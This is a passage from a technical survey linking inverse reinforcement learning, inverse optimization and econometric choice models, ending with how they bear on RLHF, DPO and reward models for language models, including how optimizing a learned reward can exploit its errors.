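A third theorem concerns small errors in the observed policy. For any behavioural model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, nearly identical policies can come from rewards that are almost as far apart as possible. With a precision of 2, a traveller with a weight of 0.501 takes A on 50.2 per cent of trips, and one with a weight of 0.499 takes it on 49.8 per cent. They rank the routes in opposite orders, so the distance between their rewards is 1, but mistaking one reward for the other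 makes each trip worse by only 0.004. The distance exaggerates the practical harm in cases like this, although the same mistake could do serious harm if someone later used the reward where more was at stake.

These are worst-case results over a very large class of rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the class may avoid some of them, but the analyst must then ensure that the smaller class still contains the true reward. Experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan with several models from behavioural psychology were more encouraging. A wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

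### Preferences or irrationality

A more flexible analyst might try to learn the behavioural model from the same data as the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that this cannot work without further assumptions. Take the traveller with a weight of 0.7 and a precision of 2. At least three explanations predict exactly the same behaviour at every toll:

| Weights on time and toll | How the traveller chooses | Advice that follows |
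|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | Usually takes the better route | Take A |
| (−0.7, −0.3) | Usually takes the worse route | Take B |
| (0, 0) | Follows a habit that happens to produce these choices | None |

Observing more trips can't distinguish these explanations, and preferring the simplest one doesn't help much. The second is the first with its signs reversed, so its description is hardly longer. The third only has to describe the behaviour, while a correct account of a real person has to describe both what they want and how they go wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) summarizes the result: a learner that favours the simplest combination of reward and behavioural model always has degenerate solutions available.

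One reply is that modest assumptions can rule out many of these explanations. If we assume that nobody enjoys delays and tolls, we can rule out the second one. If we also assume that people prefer the faster of two routes with equal tolls, their choices between such routes show how often they make mistakes, and the analyst can apply that error rate to harder choices. Both assumptions come from outside the data, so the formal argument still holds, but it seems less damaging in familiar settings than in unfamiliar ones.

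Other researchers took the behavioural model from psychology. Evans and others inferred rewards for agents whose discounting is approximately hyperbolic, so they give extra weight to the immediate future, and Singh and others inferred them for risk-sensitive agents. Shah and others instead learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, but concluded that this approach faces significant practical difficulties.

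All three explanations give the same forecast of the traveller's choices, so an analyst who only wants a forecast can ignore the problem. The problem matters to someone who wants to advise the traveller or choose on the traveller's behalf.

### Bounding the mistakes instead of modelling them

Instead of a behavioural model, Kim and colleagues use tolerances that limit each demonstrator's shortfall. To show the benefit, they compare their method with two common estimators on problems small enough to solve by hand.

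In the first problem, the rewards for routes A and B are non-negative and add up to one, and A is truly better. One careful driver takes A on 90 per cent of trips and has a limit of 0.1. Several others always take B and have a limit of 1, which any behaviour satisfies. A maximum-entropy estimator adds up the log-likelihoods of all the drivers, so the bad drivers can outweigh the careful one. With a precision of 1 for everyone, B's estimated reward is 0.85 higher than A's if there are two bad drivers, and 1 higher, the largest difference possible, if there are three.

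Under the limits, adding bad drivers changes nothing. If B's reward exceeded A's by k, the careful driver would fall short by 0.9k, so k cannot exceed 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. The remaining error goes to zero as the careful driver improves. (Kim and colleagues describe this as exact recovery, but in this construction the error is only as small as one likes.)

Giving the bad drivers a lower precision does not fix the maximum-entropy estimator, because a large enough number of them still outweighs the other drivers. A precision of zero would fix it, since the estimator would then ignore the bad drivers, but the construction does not allow this. The construction also chooses the number of bad drivers after fixing the precisions, which is a little unfair.

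The second problem concerns an estimator that learns from rankings using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one option to another is a logistic function of the difference in reward. Route A is the best of three routes, A, B and C. A driver who always takes A ranks above one who always takes C, and so does each of two drivers who take B on 95 per cent of trips and A on the rest. All three comparisons are correct, yet the best-fitting rewards are 1 for B and 0 for both A and C.

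The normalization is partly responsible. Because the rewards must add up to one, a higher reward for B leaves less for A, and two of the three comparisons are mainly about B. If each reward could take any value from 0 to 1, the best fit would give both A and B a reward of 1, and A would no longer look worse. The suboptimality limits give a correct set in this problem, but the task is easy because the data include an optimal driver with a limit of zero.

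The method's weak point is the choice of limits. Suppose that A's true reward is 1 and B's is 0, so the careful driver falls short by exactly 0.1. A limit of 0.05 excludes the true rewards, while a limit of 0.5 lets B's reward exceed A's by up to 0.56. If the analyst mistakes one of the bad drivers for a careful one and assigns a limit of 0.1, A's reward can exceed B's by at most 0.1. The method therefore depends on outside knowledge of who is competent, and it is hard to know how far someone falls short under a reward that nobody has observed. Test scores or other measured outcomes might provide this knowledge. In Kim and colleagues' experiments every demonstrator had the same limit of 0.1, so their good results did not require knowing which demonstrators were better.

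### Estimating first or training on decisions

In decision-focused learning, it is the cost-prediction model that can be wrong. Suppose first that it is right, and the mountain road's expected travel time does rise linearly with snow depth. The dispatcher needs to know the depth at which the mountain road becomes slower than the valley road.

Least squares uses every day's travel time to place the line, so its error in this depth shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of days. The error leads to the wrong road only on days when the snow is between the estimated and true depths, and on those days the two roads take almost equally long. Regret therefore shrinks with the square of the error, as 1/n.

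Now suppose the dispatcher uses direct training, picking the depth that would have given the lowest regret in the past. Only days with snow depths between two candidates help to compare them, and there are few such days when the candidates are close together. The method's error shrinks as n^(−1/3) and its regret as n^(−2/3). Cutting regret to a tenth takes about 32 times as much data with direct training, compared with about 10 times as much with least squares.

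Hu, Kallus and Mao proved in 2022 that estimating first can have this kind of advantage for linear objectives in general. Elmachtoub, Lam and others reached a similar conclusion in 2023 for a broader class of problems, and showed that estimating first does worse when the prediction model is wrong and data are plentiful.

The earlier snow example, where no straight line fitted the mountain times, shows the reversal. More days with the same snow levels would not reduce the least-squares line's average regret of 5 minutes a day, whereas the flatter line had none. Elmachtoub and Grigas describe their approach as making "better" wrong predictions. (They train with SPO+ instead of regret itself, so the rates above do not apply to it directly.)

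But predictions that are wrong in a useful way for one decision may be harmful for another. Suppose that roadworks slow the valley road from 50 minutes to 60:

| Valley time | Total regret, least-squares line | Total regret, flatter line |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 20 | 0 |
| 60 minutes | 30 | 50 |

The flatter line predicts 54 minutes for the mountain road in the heaviest snow, when it actually takes 110. The error did no harm while the valley road took 50 minutes, but now it leads the dispatcher to send the driver over the mountain. A dispatcher who expects the alternatives to change should train the model on the range of decisions it will be used for, or give more weight to prediction error.

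### Choosing where to watch the expert

Observing the expert in several settings can make a reward safer to use in new ones. Let the traveller's weights on time and toll be a and b, without requiring them to add up to one, and let t be the toll on A. A's advantage over B is then

2a + (1 − t)b.

At the original toll of 3, an analyst who knows the precision can learn only 2a − 2b from the trips, which is 0.8 for this traveller. At a toll of 6, the analyst can learn 2a − 5b, which is −0.1. Solving the two equations gives a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, which corrects the mistake at the start of this section.

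Some second settings are more useful than others. At a toll of 30, this traveller would take A less than once in a million trips, so watching would teach the analyst almost nothing more. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to choose the setting. The learner has a fixed list of transition models and can ask for demonstrations under any of them. It first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the model under which behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations determined least well.

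The aim is to minimize the largest regret across the list, where each setting's value includes the entropy term. Villin and colleagues prove that this regret falls as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, after n rounds of demonstrations, and that the rate does not depend on the number of settings. The length of the initial phase in their guarantee does depend on the number of settings, and it grows with the fourth power of the number of steps in a demonstration, but a much shorter phase was enough in their experiments. Their method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives, including imitation learning, other IRL methods and an earlier method for designing the transitions. It also generalized best to transitions outside the list.

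This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's 2022 finding that no standard model can guarantee transfer to new transitions, because that finding concerns demonstrations from a single environment and rewards of any form. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows the maximum-causal-entropy model with a known temperature. If the expert departs from this model, their bound has an extra term proportional to the expert's suboptimality. For settings outside the list, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner collects. For example, if every available route has the same scenery, the learner cannot tell from the traveller's choices how much the traveller values scenery, and that weight would matter if a new coastal road opened.

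## Why the fields developed separately and what each rediscovered

Researchers in different fields have often arrived at the same method for inferring objectives. In the preprint of their review, Chan and colleagues attribute this to IRL and inverse optimization developing in parallel, with "limited cross-pollination". The claim is plausible, but the only work they cite for it is Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper, which can't show how the two literatures developed afterwards.

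The claim has better evidence in the sentence before it, where Chan and colleagues call inverse methods for approximate dynamic programming unexplored. Approximate dynamic programming is an operations research term for methods that largely overlap with reinforcement learning, so IRL researchers had already been exploring much of this area for about two decades.

### Where each field started

| Year | Work | Field | Contribution |
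|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Kalman | Control theory | Works out when a linear controller is optimal for some quadratic cost |
| 1987 | Rust | Econometrics | Estimates a maintenance manager's costs from decisions to replace bus engines |
| 1992 | Burton and Toint | Operations research | Infer the costs of links in a network from shortest paths |
| 1998 | Russell | Machine learning | Proposes IRL informally |
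| 2000 | Ng and Russell | Machine learning | Describe all rewards that make a given policy optimal |
| 2001 | Ahuja and Orlin | Operations research | Show that the inverse of a linear program can be a linear program |
| 2010 | Erkin and others | Operations research | Infer patients' preferences by inverting an MDP |

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* came out a year before Ahuja and Orlin's paper and is similar in content. Both start from behaviour that is exactly optimal, and two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms assume that the analyst knows the entire policy. By 2010, operations researchers were working on the IRL problem itself. It is less clear when researchers in the two fields began to cite each other.

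The link between economics and machine learning came late. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) describes IRL methods as having developed independently in the two fields and presents the connections between those methods as previously unknown. It appeared 34 years after Rust's study and 13 years after maximum-entropy IRL. In control, Ab Azar, Shahmansoorian and Davoudi (2020) reviewed the history of both approaches in *From inverse optimal control to inverse reinforcement learning* because they saw a gap in the existing research.

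### What the reference lists show

The published version of Chan and colleagues' review cites 142 works in its main text. Four are about IRL: Russell's 1998 proposal, the papers by Ng and Russell and by Abbeel and Ng, and a 2021 survey by Arora and Doshi. The review also cites three works on structural estimation, the economists' term for fitting models of decision makers, but not Rust's.

Chan and colleagues discuss IRL in detail in an electronic companion, which cites 28 works, 11 of them on IRL. Those 11 make up 7 per cent of the 157 distinct works cited in the paper and its companion. This share depends on what counts as IRL, and it excludes two papers on inverse MDPs by operations researchers, which study the same problem under another name.

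Arora and Doshi's *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* lists artificial intelligence, control theory, machine learning and psychology as the communities interested in IRL, but not operations research. The abstract of another review with the same title compares IRL with apprenticeship learning and inverse optimal control but does not mention inverse optimization. These omissions, from an introduction and an abstract, are weaker evidence that the fields developed separately than a count of citations.

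Even complete counts from two surveys would prove little. Chan and colleagues cover many applications in transport, health care and energy, so the small share of IRL papers may only reflect the scope of their review. There is also no obvious benchmark for how often neighbouring fields should cite each other. A proper test would count citations across many papers and years, which Chan and colleagues do not do.

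### The case for different words and venues

Junca and Leiva write that IRL and inverse optimization for MDPs address the same problem, even though few researchers have studied the relationship. On this view, the fields developed separately because their researchers read different publications and used different terms. Ng and Russell presented their paper at a machine learning conference, while Ahuja and Orlin published theirs in the journal *Operations Research*. This separation has since weakened, and by 2018 inverse optimization papers were appearing at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

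Even shared terms can cause confusion. Arora and Doshi describe inverse optimal control as learning a map from states to actions, without necessarily recovering the rewards. Pauwels and colleagues use the same term for finding an unknown cost function. A reader who relied on the first definition could easily overlook work that uses the second.

Economics is the best test of this explanation. Dynamic discrete choice and maximum-entropy IRL are equivalent models, but Kang describes their literatures as having "completely different vocabularies". A difference between the models therefore cannot explain why the literatures developed separately. Economists and roboticists use the results differently, but both could have used the same theorems.

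### The case for different problems

The other explanation is that operations researchers usually know the constraints and study one-shot decisions, while IRL researchers deal with unknown transitions, long horizons and many states. Chan and colleagues note that the optimality conditions become too hard to use when the state and action spaces are large and the analyst has only trajectories. For example, ten state variables with ten levels each give ten billion states, and the conditions include an inequality for every action in every state.

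The fields also had different aims. Many inverse optimization problems are design problems, in which the analyst already knows the agent's objective and looks for prices or incentives that will lead to a desired decision. In one application, a regulator computes the lowest-risk routes for lorries carrying hazardous materials, then finds tolls that make the carrier choose those routes.

A similar calculation applies when a planner wants to move a traveller with a weight of 0.3 on time from route B to route A. Route A costs this traveller 2.4 and route B costs 1.6, so the planner must raise the toll on B by at least 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. The planner has no noisy data to worry about, and having many workable tolls is an advantage because the planner can choose the most convenient one. A researcher who mostly solves problems like this has little reason to develop margins or models of error.

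In Arora and Doshi's best-known example of IRL, researchers recorded an expert operator flying a helicopter, inferred the operator's preferences over 24 features, and used the resulting reward to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. They needed a method that could work from recorded flights and produce a reward for further training.

However, these differences were smaller when the fields began. In their account of classical IRL, Arora and Doshi assume that the analyst knows all the transition probabilities, just as operations researchers usually know the constraints. Chan and colleagues call early IRL methods fundamentally similar to inverse MDPs and say that later methods draw more on machine learning. The boundary still isn't strict. In 2022, two operations researchers, Ghatrani and Ghate, published a paper on inverse MDPs with unknown transition probabilities.

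Differences in substance are a good explanation for why the methods diverged after 2000, but not for why researchers took so long to notice what the methods still had in common. Differences in vocabulary and publication venues explain that delay more convincingly.

### What earlier knowledge would have saved

| Shared idea | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| All objectives that explain a decision | Ng and Russell, 2000; Ahuja and Orlin, 2001 | Erkin and others, 2010; Metelli and others, 2021 |
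| Adding one alternative at a time | Abbeel and Ng, 2004 | Wang, 2009 |
| Suboptimality loss | Structured perceptron, 2002 | Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2015 |
| Suboptimality loss with a margin | Maximum-margin Markov networks, 2003 | Augmented suboptimality loss, 2023 |
| Exponential choices in an MDP | Rust, 1987 | Maximum causal entropy, 2010 |

These dates don't prove that the later researchers were unaware of the earlier work. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues, for example, state that their augmented suboptimality loss can coincide with maximum margin planning.

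Knowing the earlier work would have saved only a little effort. Once an MDP is written as a linear program, Ahuja and Orlin's argument gives the inverse-feasible set in a few lines. But Metelli and others later studied how many samples an analyst needs to estimate the set of feasible rewards, which the papers of 2000 and 2001 do not cover.

Chan and colleagues describe Wang's method for problems with whole-number decisions. The method finds an objective that makes the observed decision best among the alternatives found so far, solves the forward problem to find a new alternative, and repeats. Abbeel and Ng had earlier done much the same with policies. The overlap probably did little harm, because optimization textbooks already covered the general technique, known as cutting planes.

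The older literature had a useful theorem for the suboptimality loss. In 2002, Collins extended the perceptron, an early learning algorithm, to structured outputs. To learn an unknown objective r, his algorithm starts at r = 0 and, after every wrong prediction, adds x − x̂, the observed decision minus the predicted one. Suppose that r\* has length 1, the observed decision always beats every alternative by at least δ under r\*, and no two available decisions are more than R apart.

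Each correction raises r\* · r by at least δ. It raises ‖r‖² by at most R², because the learner had scored x̂ at least as highly as x. After k mistakes, therefore,

kδ ≤ r\* · r ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ R√k,

so k is at most R²/δ². At the original tolls, for a traveller who never errs and has a true weight of 0.8, the limit is three wrong recommendations, however many trips the analyst observes. Each mistake costs 1.2, so the average regret is at most 0.1 after 36 trips. The general bound from online learning, which ignores the gap between the routes, needed about 71,000.

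Bärmann and colleagues' 2017 algorithm makes essentially the same correction, so this theorem could have given inverse optimization a bound on total regret from the start, at least when the best decision is better than every other by a fixed amount. The 2025 result of Sakaue and colleagues would still have been needed, because its weaker gap assumption also covers some continuous decisions.

Operations researchers may have lost the most by not adopting the margin sooner. It was available from 2003, so they could have added it to the suboptimality loss when they introduced that loss in 2015. In the 2023 experiments with noisy decisions, the version with a margin was more accurate and took little extra computation. They could also have learned from work on structured prediction that losses with a margin can be inconsistent. The extension to decisions that mix continuous and whole-number variables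 was new.

**Exponential choices.** Economists had two results that could have helped IRL researchers. One was Hotz and Miller's 1993 method, which avoids solving the decision problem repeatedly. Sanghvi and colleagues connect it and other economic methods to maximum causal entropy. In 2025, Junca and Leiva were still criticizing established IRL methods for the computation needed to run reinforcement learning in an inner loop. However, Hotz and Miller's method needs good estimates of the choice probabilities, which are hard to get when there are many states.

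Kang traces the other result, on reward shaping, to Magnac and Thesmar, who in 2002 used an anchor action, one whose reward the analyst already knows. If every state has an anchor action, and the analyst also knows the transitions, the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks, the choice probabilities determine all the other rewards. In the city with 100 junctions, one known reward at each junction supplies the 100 equations that the choice probabilities do not provide.

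In the two-state example, suppose the analyst sets the rewards for staying and for being in state 2 to zero. For the expert who stays with probability 0.1, the reward for going must then be 4.5. But this answer depends on the analyst's choice to set those two rewards to zero. If the expert actually values being in state 2, the analyst will attribute that value to the move.

### Papers that connect the fields

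Several papers from 2025 and 2026 connect these literatures directly. Junca and Leiva's 2025 paper derives apprenticeship learning from inverse optimization. Two other 2025 papers, *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* and the online learning paper by Sakaue and colleagues, bring losses from structured prediction into inverse optimization. Kang's 2026 lecture note covers economic and machine learning methods in one notation.

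Dong presents IRL as a quadratic program that combines ideas from three fields. The program uses the linear Bellman conditions of an inverse MDP, compares single actions as Ng and Russell did, and allows a separate shortfall for every action the expert did not choose, as in a support vector machine. It minimizes ½‖θ‖² plus a constant times the sum of these shortfalls, where θ contains the reward weights. It assumes a finite MDP with known transitions, so it connects inverse optimization with classical IRL more than with recent large-scale methods.

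*Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) still treats IRL as a separate, adjacent area, describing its guarantees as typically concerning policy learning, stability or sample complexity rather than identifiability and regret in allocation problems. This distinction is reasonable for allocation problems, but since Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, IRL researchers have studied which rewards can be identified from behaviour. The 2025 paper's short passage on IRL and inverse optimal control cites only three works, the most recent from 2020.

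## What carries over to reward models for AI systems

Developers of language models want answers that people prefer, but nobody can write that objective down. Li and colleagues describe the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate answers written by people. In the second, annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that scores each answer. In the third, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The second stage is an inverse problem, and the third solves the forward problem with the learned objective.

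### A comparison is a choice between two options

Let r(s, y) be the reward for response y to prompt s. In the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(s, y) − r(s, y′)))).

This is the formula for the error-prone traveller with τ = 1. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded judgement. The entropy-regularized loss for a feasible set with only these two options is

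log(exp r(s, y) + exp r(s, y′)) − r(s, y) = log(1 + exp(−(r(s, y) − r(s, y′)))),

which is the same loss. It is therefore convex in the rewards, though not in the parameters of the network that computes them.

Li and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming a person who can choose any response but is penalized for departing from a default distribution. Restricting this person to two responses gives the Bradley-Terry model only if the default makes both equally probable. Suppose the default makes y four times as probable as y′. Someone who values the two equally would then choose y 80 per cent of the time, and the fitted reward for y would be higher by log 4, or 1.39, solely because of the default.

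### Direct preference optimization

The third stage of RLHF penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model π₀, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, the forward problem is

maximize Σ π(y | s) r(s, y) − τ Σ π(y | s) log(π(y | s)/π₀(y | s)).

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when π equals π₀. If π₀ is uniform, this is the entropy-regularized problem again, apart from a constant. The Lagrangian argument from maximum-entropy IRL then gives

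π(y | s) = π₀(y | s) exp(r(s, y)/τ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and others used this formula in reverse in 2023:

r(s, y) = τ log(π(y | s)/π₀(y | s)) + τ log Z(s).

Computing Z(s) would require a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so τ log Z(s) cancels and leaves

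log(1 + exp(−τh)), where h = log(π(y | s)/π₀(y | s)) − log(π(y′ | s)/π₀(y′ | s)).

This is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers can use it to train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The cancellation also means the data cannot determine the constant. Adding any number that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes neither the comparisons nor the best policy. This is potential-based shaping again. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) avoids the constant by measuring only how far a response falls short of the best one for its prompt.

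The missing constant is harmless when a model chooses between answers to one question. It matters if a developer compares scores across questions, for example by withholding every answer that scores below 2. Two reward models that agree on every comparison between answers to the same question could then withhold different answers.

### Reward gaps that grow without limit

As in other models with an entropy term, the zero reward does not fit the data trivially, because it has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, for every judgement. But if every annotator prefers y to y′, the loss falls towards zero as the reward gap grows, so no finite gap is best. A dataset with only one judgement per pair looks unanimous on every pair, even when the annotators would have disagreed.

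The gap grows slowly for a single pair. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 takes it from 0 to about 6.9 after 1,000 steps and to 13.8 after a million. But in the limit, DPO yields a model that never produces y′, whatever the value of τ. The penalty meant to keep the model near π₀ no longer does so for this pair.

Several remedies make the best gap finite:

- **Penalizing the gap.** Adding 0.05 times the squared gap to the loss gives a gap of 1.63 after one judgement and 3.36 after ten unanimous ones.
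- **Requiring only a margin.** The hinge loss from maximum-margin training stops rewarding a larger gap once the margin is met.
- **Aiming for a fixed value.** Azar and others proposed in 2023 to minimize (h − 1/(2τ))². If a share p of annotators prefers y, the fitted h is (2p − 1)/(2τ), so τ matters again even when p = 1.

In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) penalize rapid changes in the reward along a trajectory and report that this works well in practice. They also prove that if the total loss is below log 2, the reward ranks every compared pair correctly. But with 300,000 comparisons, a loss that low requires a typical reward gap of about 13 between the two items in a pair, so the guarantee applies only when the gaps are already large.

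The evidence on how much unbounded gaps matter is mixed. Li and colleagues cite reports that DPO can be unstable in training. But in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons with error-free labels, and the models still became more useful as the data grew. Training made only one pass through the data, which probably stopped the gaps from growing very far.

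### Annotators who make mistakes and annotators who disagree

Assuming a precision of 1 instead of 2 doubles every estimated reward gap. This doubling didn't change the traveller's best route, but in RLHF the scale of the rewards determines how far the model moves from π₀, and doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving τ.

The error is worse when annotators differ. Suppose two prompts each have two responses with a true reward gap of 1. A careful annotator with a precision of 2 judges the first pair many times, and a careless one with a precision of 0.5 judges the second pair many times. An analyst who assumes a precision of 1 for both will estimate gaps of 2 and 0.5. With τ = 1 and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the trained model gives the better response 88 per cent of the time for the first prompt and 62 per cent for the second. Both figures should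 be 73 per cent. Brown and colleagues allow a separate precision for each source of feedback, but an analyst must still choose or estimate these precisions.

Using a different precision doesn't let a reward model represent annotators who want different things. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes a mistake. If everyone compares every pair, the Bradley-Terry fit puts B 0.31 above A and C 1.24 below A, although a majority prefers A to both alternatives. If the annotators compare only A and B, the fit puts A 0.41 above B. B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but whether A or B scores higher here depends on which pairs the annotators compare. Collecting more judgements of the same kind reduces the sampling error but doesn't remove this dependence.

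Demonstrators can also share systematic errors. In Kim and colleagues' 2026 arithmetic test, each problem needed a chain of one to five tool calls, and each of five demonstrators inserted a dummy call wherever a problem needed a tool they didn't know. With all five in the data, four out of five used any given tool wrongly, which explains how a maximum-entropy model could do worse than a constant reward. Kim and colleagues' method ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 63.7 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with five, averaged over ten runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model.

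Kim and colleagues chose this measure to avoid further policy training, so the test doesn't show that a model trained on the score would solve more problems. But it suggests that limiting each demonstrator's shortfall can help with errors that averaging would preserve.

### Reading supervised fine-tuning as IRL

A language model's state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or parts of words) produced so far, and its action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic because the next state is always the current state plus that token. Prompts vary, but the analyst can average over the prompts in the data, so the starting state adds no randomness either. Maximum likelihood and min-max IRL therefore have the same solutions for this problem, even on a finite sample.

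Supervised fine-tuning is a form of behavioural cloning, so by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem it is equivalent to min-max IRL over rewards of the form τ log π(a | s). This equivalence doesn't require deterministic transitions, though they matter when the analysis starts from another class of rewards, such as weighted sums of features. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposed interpreting fine-tuning as IRL two years before the theorem.

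The equivalence lets researchers apply results about one method to the other, but they can learn very little about values from it. When the entropy term is included, every policy is optimal for a reward equal to the logarithm of its own probabilities. If the demonstrations contain a common spelling mistake, this reward favours the mistake. The interpretation would be more informative if the reward class excluded some behaviour, but log-probability rewards exclude only what the network cannot represent.

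### Linear programs for demonstrations and comparisons

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, combine demonstrations and comparisons without a model of how people choose. Demonstrations supply the conditions for the inverse-feasible set, with a tolerance and with estimates in place of the unknown transitions. Each comparison adds one linear constraint,

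return of the rejected trajectory − return of the preferred one ≤ ε,

and every reward must lie between −1 and 1. The limits on the rewards prevent unbounded gaps, but the zero reward still satisfies everything when ε is zero or more. To exclude it, they use a poor baseline policy to select a reward, as Kim and colleagues did again in 2026.

The constraints don't depend on how often people agree. If 99 annotators prefer y and one prefers y′, the gap between the two rewards can't exceed ε in either direction, just as if the annotators had split 50 to 50. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the 99-to-1 split would give a gap of 4.6.

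They also prove a guarantee for new comparisons. Under this bound, with 1,000 recorded comparisons, a reward in the set violates at most 3.9 per cent of new ones by more than ε, with 95 per cent confidence. The bound has no term for the number of unknown rewards, so it can only hold for a reward fixed before the analyst sees the comparisons. A reward chosen afterwards could fit all 1,000 and still be wrong about most new comparisons.

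The experiments used random MDPs with ten states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.95. The researchers ran each sample size 200 times and measured how far the optimal occupancy measure under the learned reward was from the true one. The linear programs generally did better than maximum likelihood on demonstrations, and adding comparisons helped further. With comparisons alone, the linear programs' error fell faster than that of a cautious version of maximum likelihood.

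These tests favour the method somewhat. The simulated evaluator always preferred the better trajectory, which suits hard constraints and violates the Bradley-Terry model. The true reward was also 1.0 for one action and 0.9 for the other in every state, so the best policy required no planning. None of the tests involved a language model. The guarantee for demonstrations would be useless for a language model, because its error bound grows with the square root of the number of state-action pairs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion pairs at the second token of an answer to a single prompt.

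### Learning from one correct answer among many

Many questions have several correct answers, but a demonstration shows only one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) treats supervised fine-tuning as single-step apprenticeship learning. It assumes that the rule determining which answers are correct belongs to a limited class, but it lets the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. The paper shows that maximizing likelihood can fail in this setting and gives a method that needs a number of demonstrations that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules.

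The argument is short. Give each candidate rule an equal share of a total weight of 1. For each question:

1. Give the answer that rules with the most total weight call correct.
2. After seeing the demonstrated answer, discard every rule that calls it wrong.
3. Double the weight of every remaining rule that calls the learner's answer wrong.

The rules supporting the learner's answer had at least as much total weight as those supporting the demonstrated one. The weight added in step 3 is therefore no larger than the weight discarded in step 2, and the total never rises above 1. The true rule survives every round, and its weight doubles after each wrong answer. With n rules, its weight after k mistakes is at least 2ᵏ/n, which cannot exceed 1, so k is at most log₂ n. A learner with a million candidate rules makes at most 19 mistakes, even though nobody tells it which answers were wrong.

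Dewasurendra extends this to continuous rewards by holding one vote across rules with different tolerances for error, and connects it to online inverse optimization. *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization* (2018) had the similar goal of making decisions as good as the expert's without necessarily finding the true objective. For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, Dewasurendra bounds total regret by a multiple of d, regardless of the number of rounds. For the traveller at the original tolls, the bound is about 32, which guarantees an average regret below 0.1 after 316 trips. The general bound by Sakaue and colleagues gives the same guarantee after about 71,000 trips.

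The improvement relies on a vote among rules whose number can grow exponentially with d. The winning answer may not be optimal under any single objective, so the method gives good decisions without estimating a reward. Its regret bound for neural networks is at least three times the number of weights, multiplied by the largest possible regret in one round. For a network with 600 million weights, this bound is uninformative until there are well over a billion demonstrations. The experiments used a constructed stress test and film ratings from ten users, which are very different from language-model training.

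### Feasible sets, solvers and features

Inverse optimization usually relies on three things that language models lack. The first is a manageable feasible set. A language model's feasible set is known in principle, since any sequence of tokens is allowed, but a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens. Once a model uses tools or talks to a user, the next state also depends on replies that the developer can't predict, so transitions are no longer deterministic.

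Computing the suboptimality loss requires the best decision, and there is also no exact solver to find it. Reinforcement learning or sampling finds only a good one. If the search misses better responses, the estimated loss is too low and the reward looks more consistent with the data than it is. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem during reward training because the feasible set contains only two responses, which is a good reason for their popularity.

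The traveller's objective had two features, so a few well-chosen tolls could identify it. A reward network learns its own features and has hundreds of millions of parameters. A dataset of comparisons does not determine the scores of most possible responses.

### When a strong optimizer exploits the errors

Those undetermined scores matter because optimization selects the highest scores, and some scores are high only because of errors. Suppose 8,192 responses are equally good and their estimated rewards have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The top response will score about 3.8 above the average, even though it is no better than the others. If the largest overestimates fall on bad responses, choosing by score makes the answers worse.

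Gao and others found in 2023 that the true reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, then falls. Aouad and colleagues studied how the height of this peak depends on the amount of comparison data. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts. The smaller models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They tested these models on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses each, by sampling N responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

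Their theory treats the true rewards as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence limit of K, the gain over the reference model is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term comes from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of n normal draws exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 log n). Ten times as much data therefore justifies raising K by only about 2.3.

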